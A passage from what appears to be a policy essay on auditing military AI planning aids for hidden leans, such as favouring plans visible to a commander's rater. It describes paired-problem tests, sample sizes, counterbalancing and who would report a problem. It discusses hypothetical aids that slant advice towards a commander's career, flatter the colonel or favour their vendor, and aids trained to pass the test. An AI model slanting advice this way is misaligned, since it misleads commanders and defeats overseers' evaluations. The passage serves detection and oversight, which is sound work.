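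Testers can check whether an aid favors plans that are more visible to the rater by giving a copy of it planning problems that each have two equally good plans. One plan in each pair is more visible, perhaps because its main event takes place where the colonel will be. The testers count how often the aid ranks that plan first. Ten problems are enough to expose an aid that always does so, but detecting a slight lean takes many more. Testers would also need a panel of experienced officers to confirm that the two plans in each pair are equally good for the mission.

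With 194 pairs, an aid without a lean would do so about 97 times, and testers would suspect a career lean if the count reached about 111. They would catch a 60 percent preference four times out of five. They would wrongly suspect an even-handed aid of leaning one way or the other about one time in twenty. Smaller leans need many more pairs. The last column of the table assumes that a commander meets 20 close calls in a two-year tour.

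| Aid prefers the visible plan | Pairs needed | Time for one commander to meet as many close calls |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 47 | About 5 years |
| 60% | 194 | About 19 years |
| 55% | About 780 | About 78 years |

Even a commander who kept perfect records of 20 close calls would have only about a 13 percent chance of detecting a 60 percent preference. The army therefore has to run the test centrally. If three officers spend 15 minutes each on every pair, rating 194 pairs takes about 146 hours and rating 780 takes 585. That is too much for a battalion at war but manageable for a ministry, which can reuse the rated pairs to test every aid it buys.

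The panel is the weak point because it may miss real differences between the plans. If it overlooks a real advantage of the visible plan in one pair out of five, an even-handed aid would rank the visible plan first in all of those pairs and in half of the rest, or 60 percent overall. The testers would then accuse the aid of careerism when it had only noticed advantages that the panel missed.

Testers can largely avoid this by writing each problem twice, with the colonel at the northern crossing in one version and at the southern in the other. An aid that prefers the northern crossing for its firm banks chooses it both times, so the two results cancel out, while an aid that follows the colonel changes its choice. The testers could also move the date of the next evaluation report, which should make no difference to an aid planning for the mission. *BiasLab* (2026) uses a related technique on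 language models, framing the same question in two opposing ways to measure which side a model favours.

*BiasLab* also gives a reason not to rely on asking the aid itself. All the models it tested preferred hiring with AI assistance, and the paper warns organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to adopt AI.

If the test finds a lean, testers can measure how much harm it takes to outweigh it. They make the visible plan gradually worse, adding one broken-down truck at a time, until the aid stops choosing it. A lean that disappears after one truck is of little concern, but a command has reason to withdraw an aid that still chooses the plan when it would mean losing a platoon.

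The test detects only the motive that the testers thought of, so an aid that favours its vendor's drones could pass. A vendor that obtained the problems could train an aid to do well on them. An army that tests 40 even-handed aids should expect about two false alarms, so it should retest any flagged aid on new problems before accusing anybody. It would also have to retest an aid whenever the vendor retrained it. The testers need a copy they can query freely, as do model-level auditors, and contracts do not always provide one.

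### Responsible AI officers and incident records

CSET's 2025 report makes five recommendations, all about people and organisations. Commanders should set the conditions under which units may use an aid, operators should train and qualify, and units should be certified regularly. Each unit should also have a Responsible AI officer, and the Pentagon should keep a central record of incidents.

Regular certification comes closest to a test for hidden leans, because Probasco and colleagues want units to share performance data with data scientists and analysts, who could run the paired test as part of certification. The other measures would help more with ordinary mistakes. An operator who passes a demanding exam learns to spot when an aid is working on a task beyond its abilities, but the commander's aid is capable of its task.

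The Responsible AI officer is modelled on the safety officers that many units already have, and would explain the technology, report problems and record harm. Safety reporting works partly because a crash is hard to overlook. Slanted advice from an aid causes no crash, so an officer who waited for an incident would have nothing to report.

The central record could still help if officers also reported things that merely seemed odd. A maintenance officer might complain that the aid's plans keep postponing servicing until the evaluation report is in. One complaint looks like grumbling, but the same complaint from ten battalions would be a reason to run the test. Probasco and colleagues want operators and researchers to be able to search the record, and would make at least some reports public.

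### Who would report it?

The commander has less reason than anyone to report an aid that helps the commander's own career. A Responsible AI officer inside the battalion may have little more reason to report it, because the commander probably writes or influences that officer's evaluation. The officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras filed false reports about much smaller matters.

The colonel might resent being steered by a subordinate's software, but would also benefit if it made the battalion look successful, because that makes the brigade look successful and the colonel is rated too. An aid that shaded its estimates towards the colonel's opinions would seem unusually perceptive. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed professionals, and those who saw a conflict between their company's interests and their own idea of fairness put the company first.

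Above the level of individual commands, the Pentagon rewards fast deployment of AI. According to Air University, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the chief digital and AI office would define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for its main projects and report on them at least monthly. That office would be an obvious place to test aids centrally. But the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the department moved the office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief to drive AI adoption. Staff whose superiors track deployment speed have a reason not to look hard for a fault that no user has complained about, so inspectors with no stake in adoption would be a better choice.

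Some people do have a motive to speak up. The next commander inherits the vehicles that missed their servicing, but also inherits the aid. Officers passed over for promotion might suspect that a rival had better software, though they have no access to it.

The army could also reduce what commanders lose by reporting a problem with the aid. If it took the aid away only from the commander who complained, that commander would lose an advantage that rivals kept. If a complaint instead led to a central test and the army corrected every copy at once, no commander would fall behind the others.
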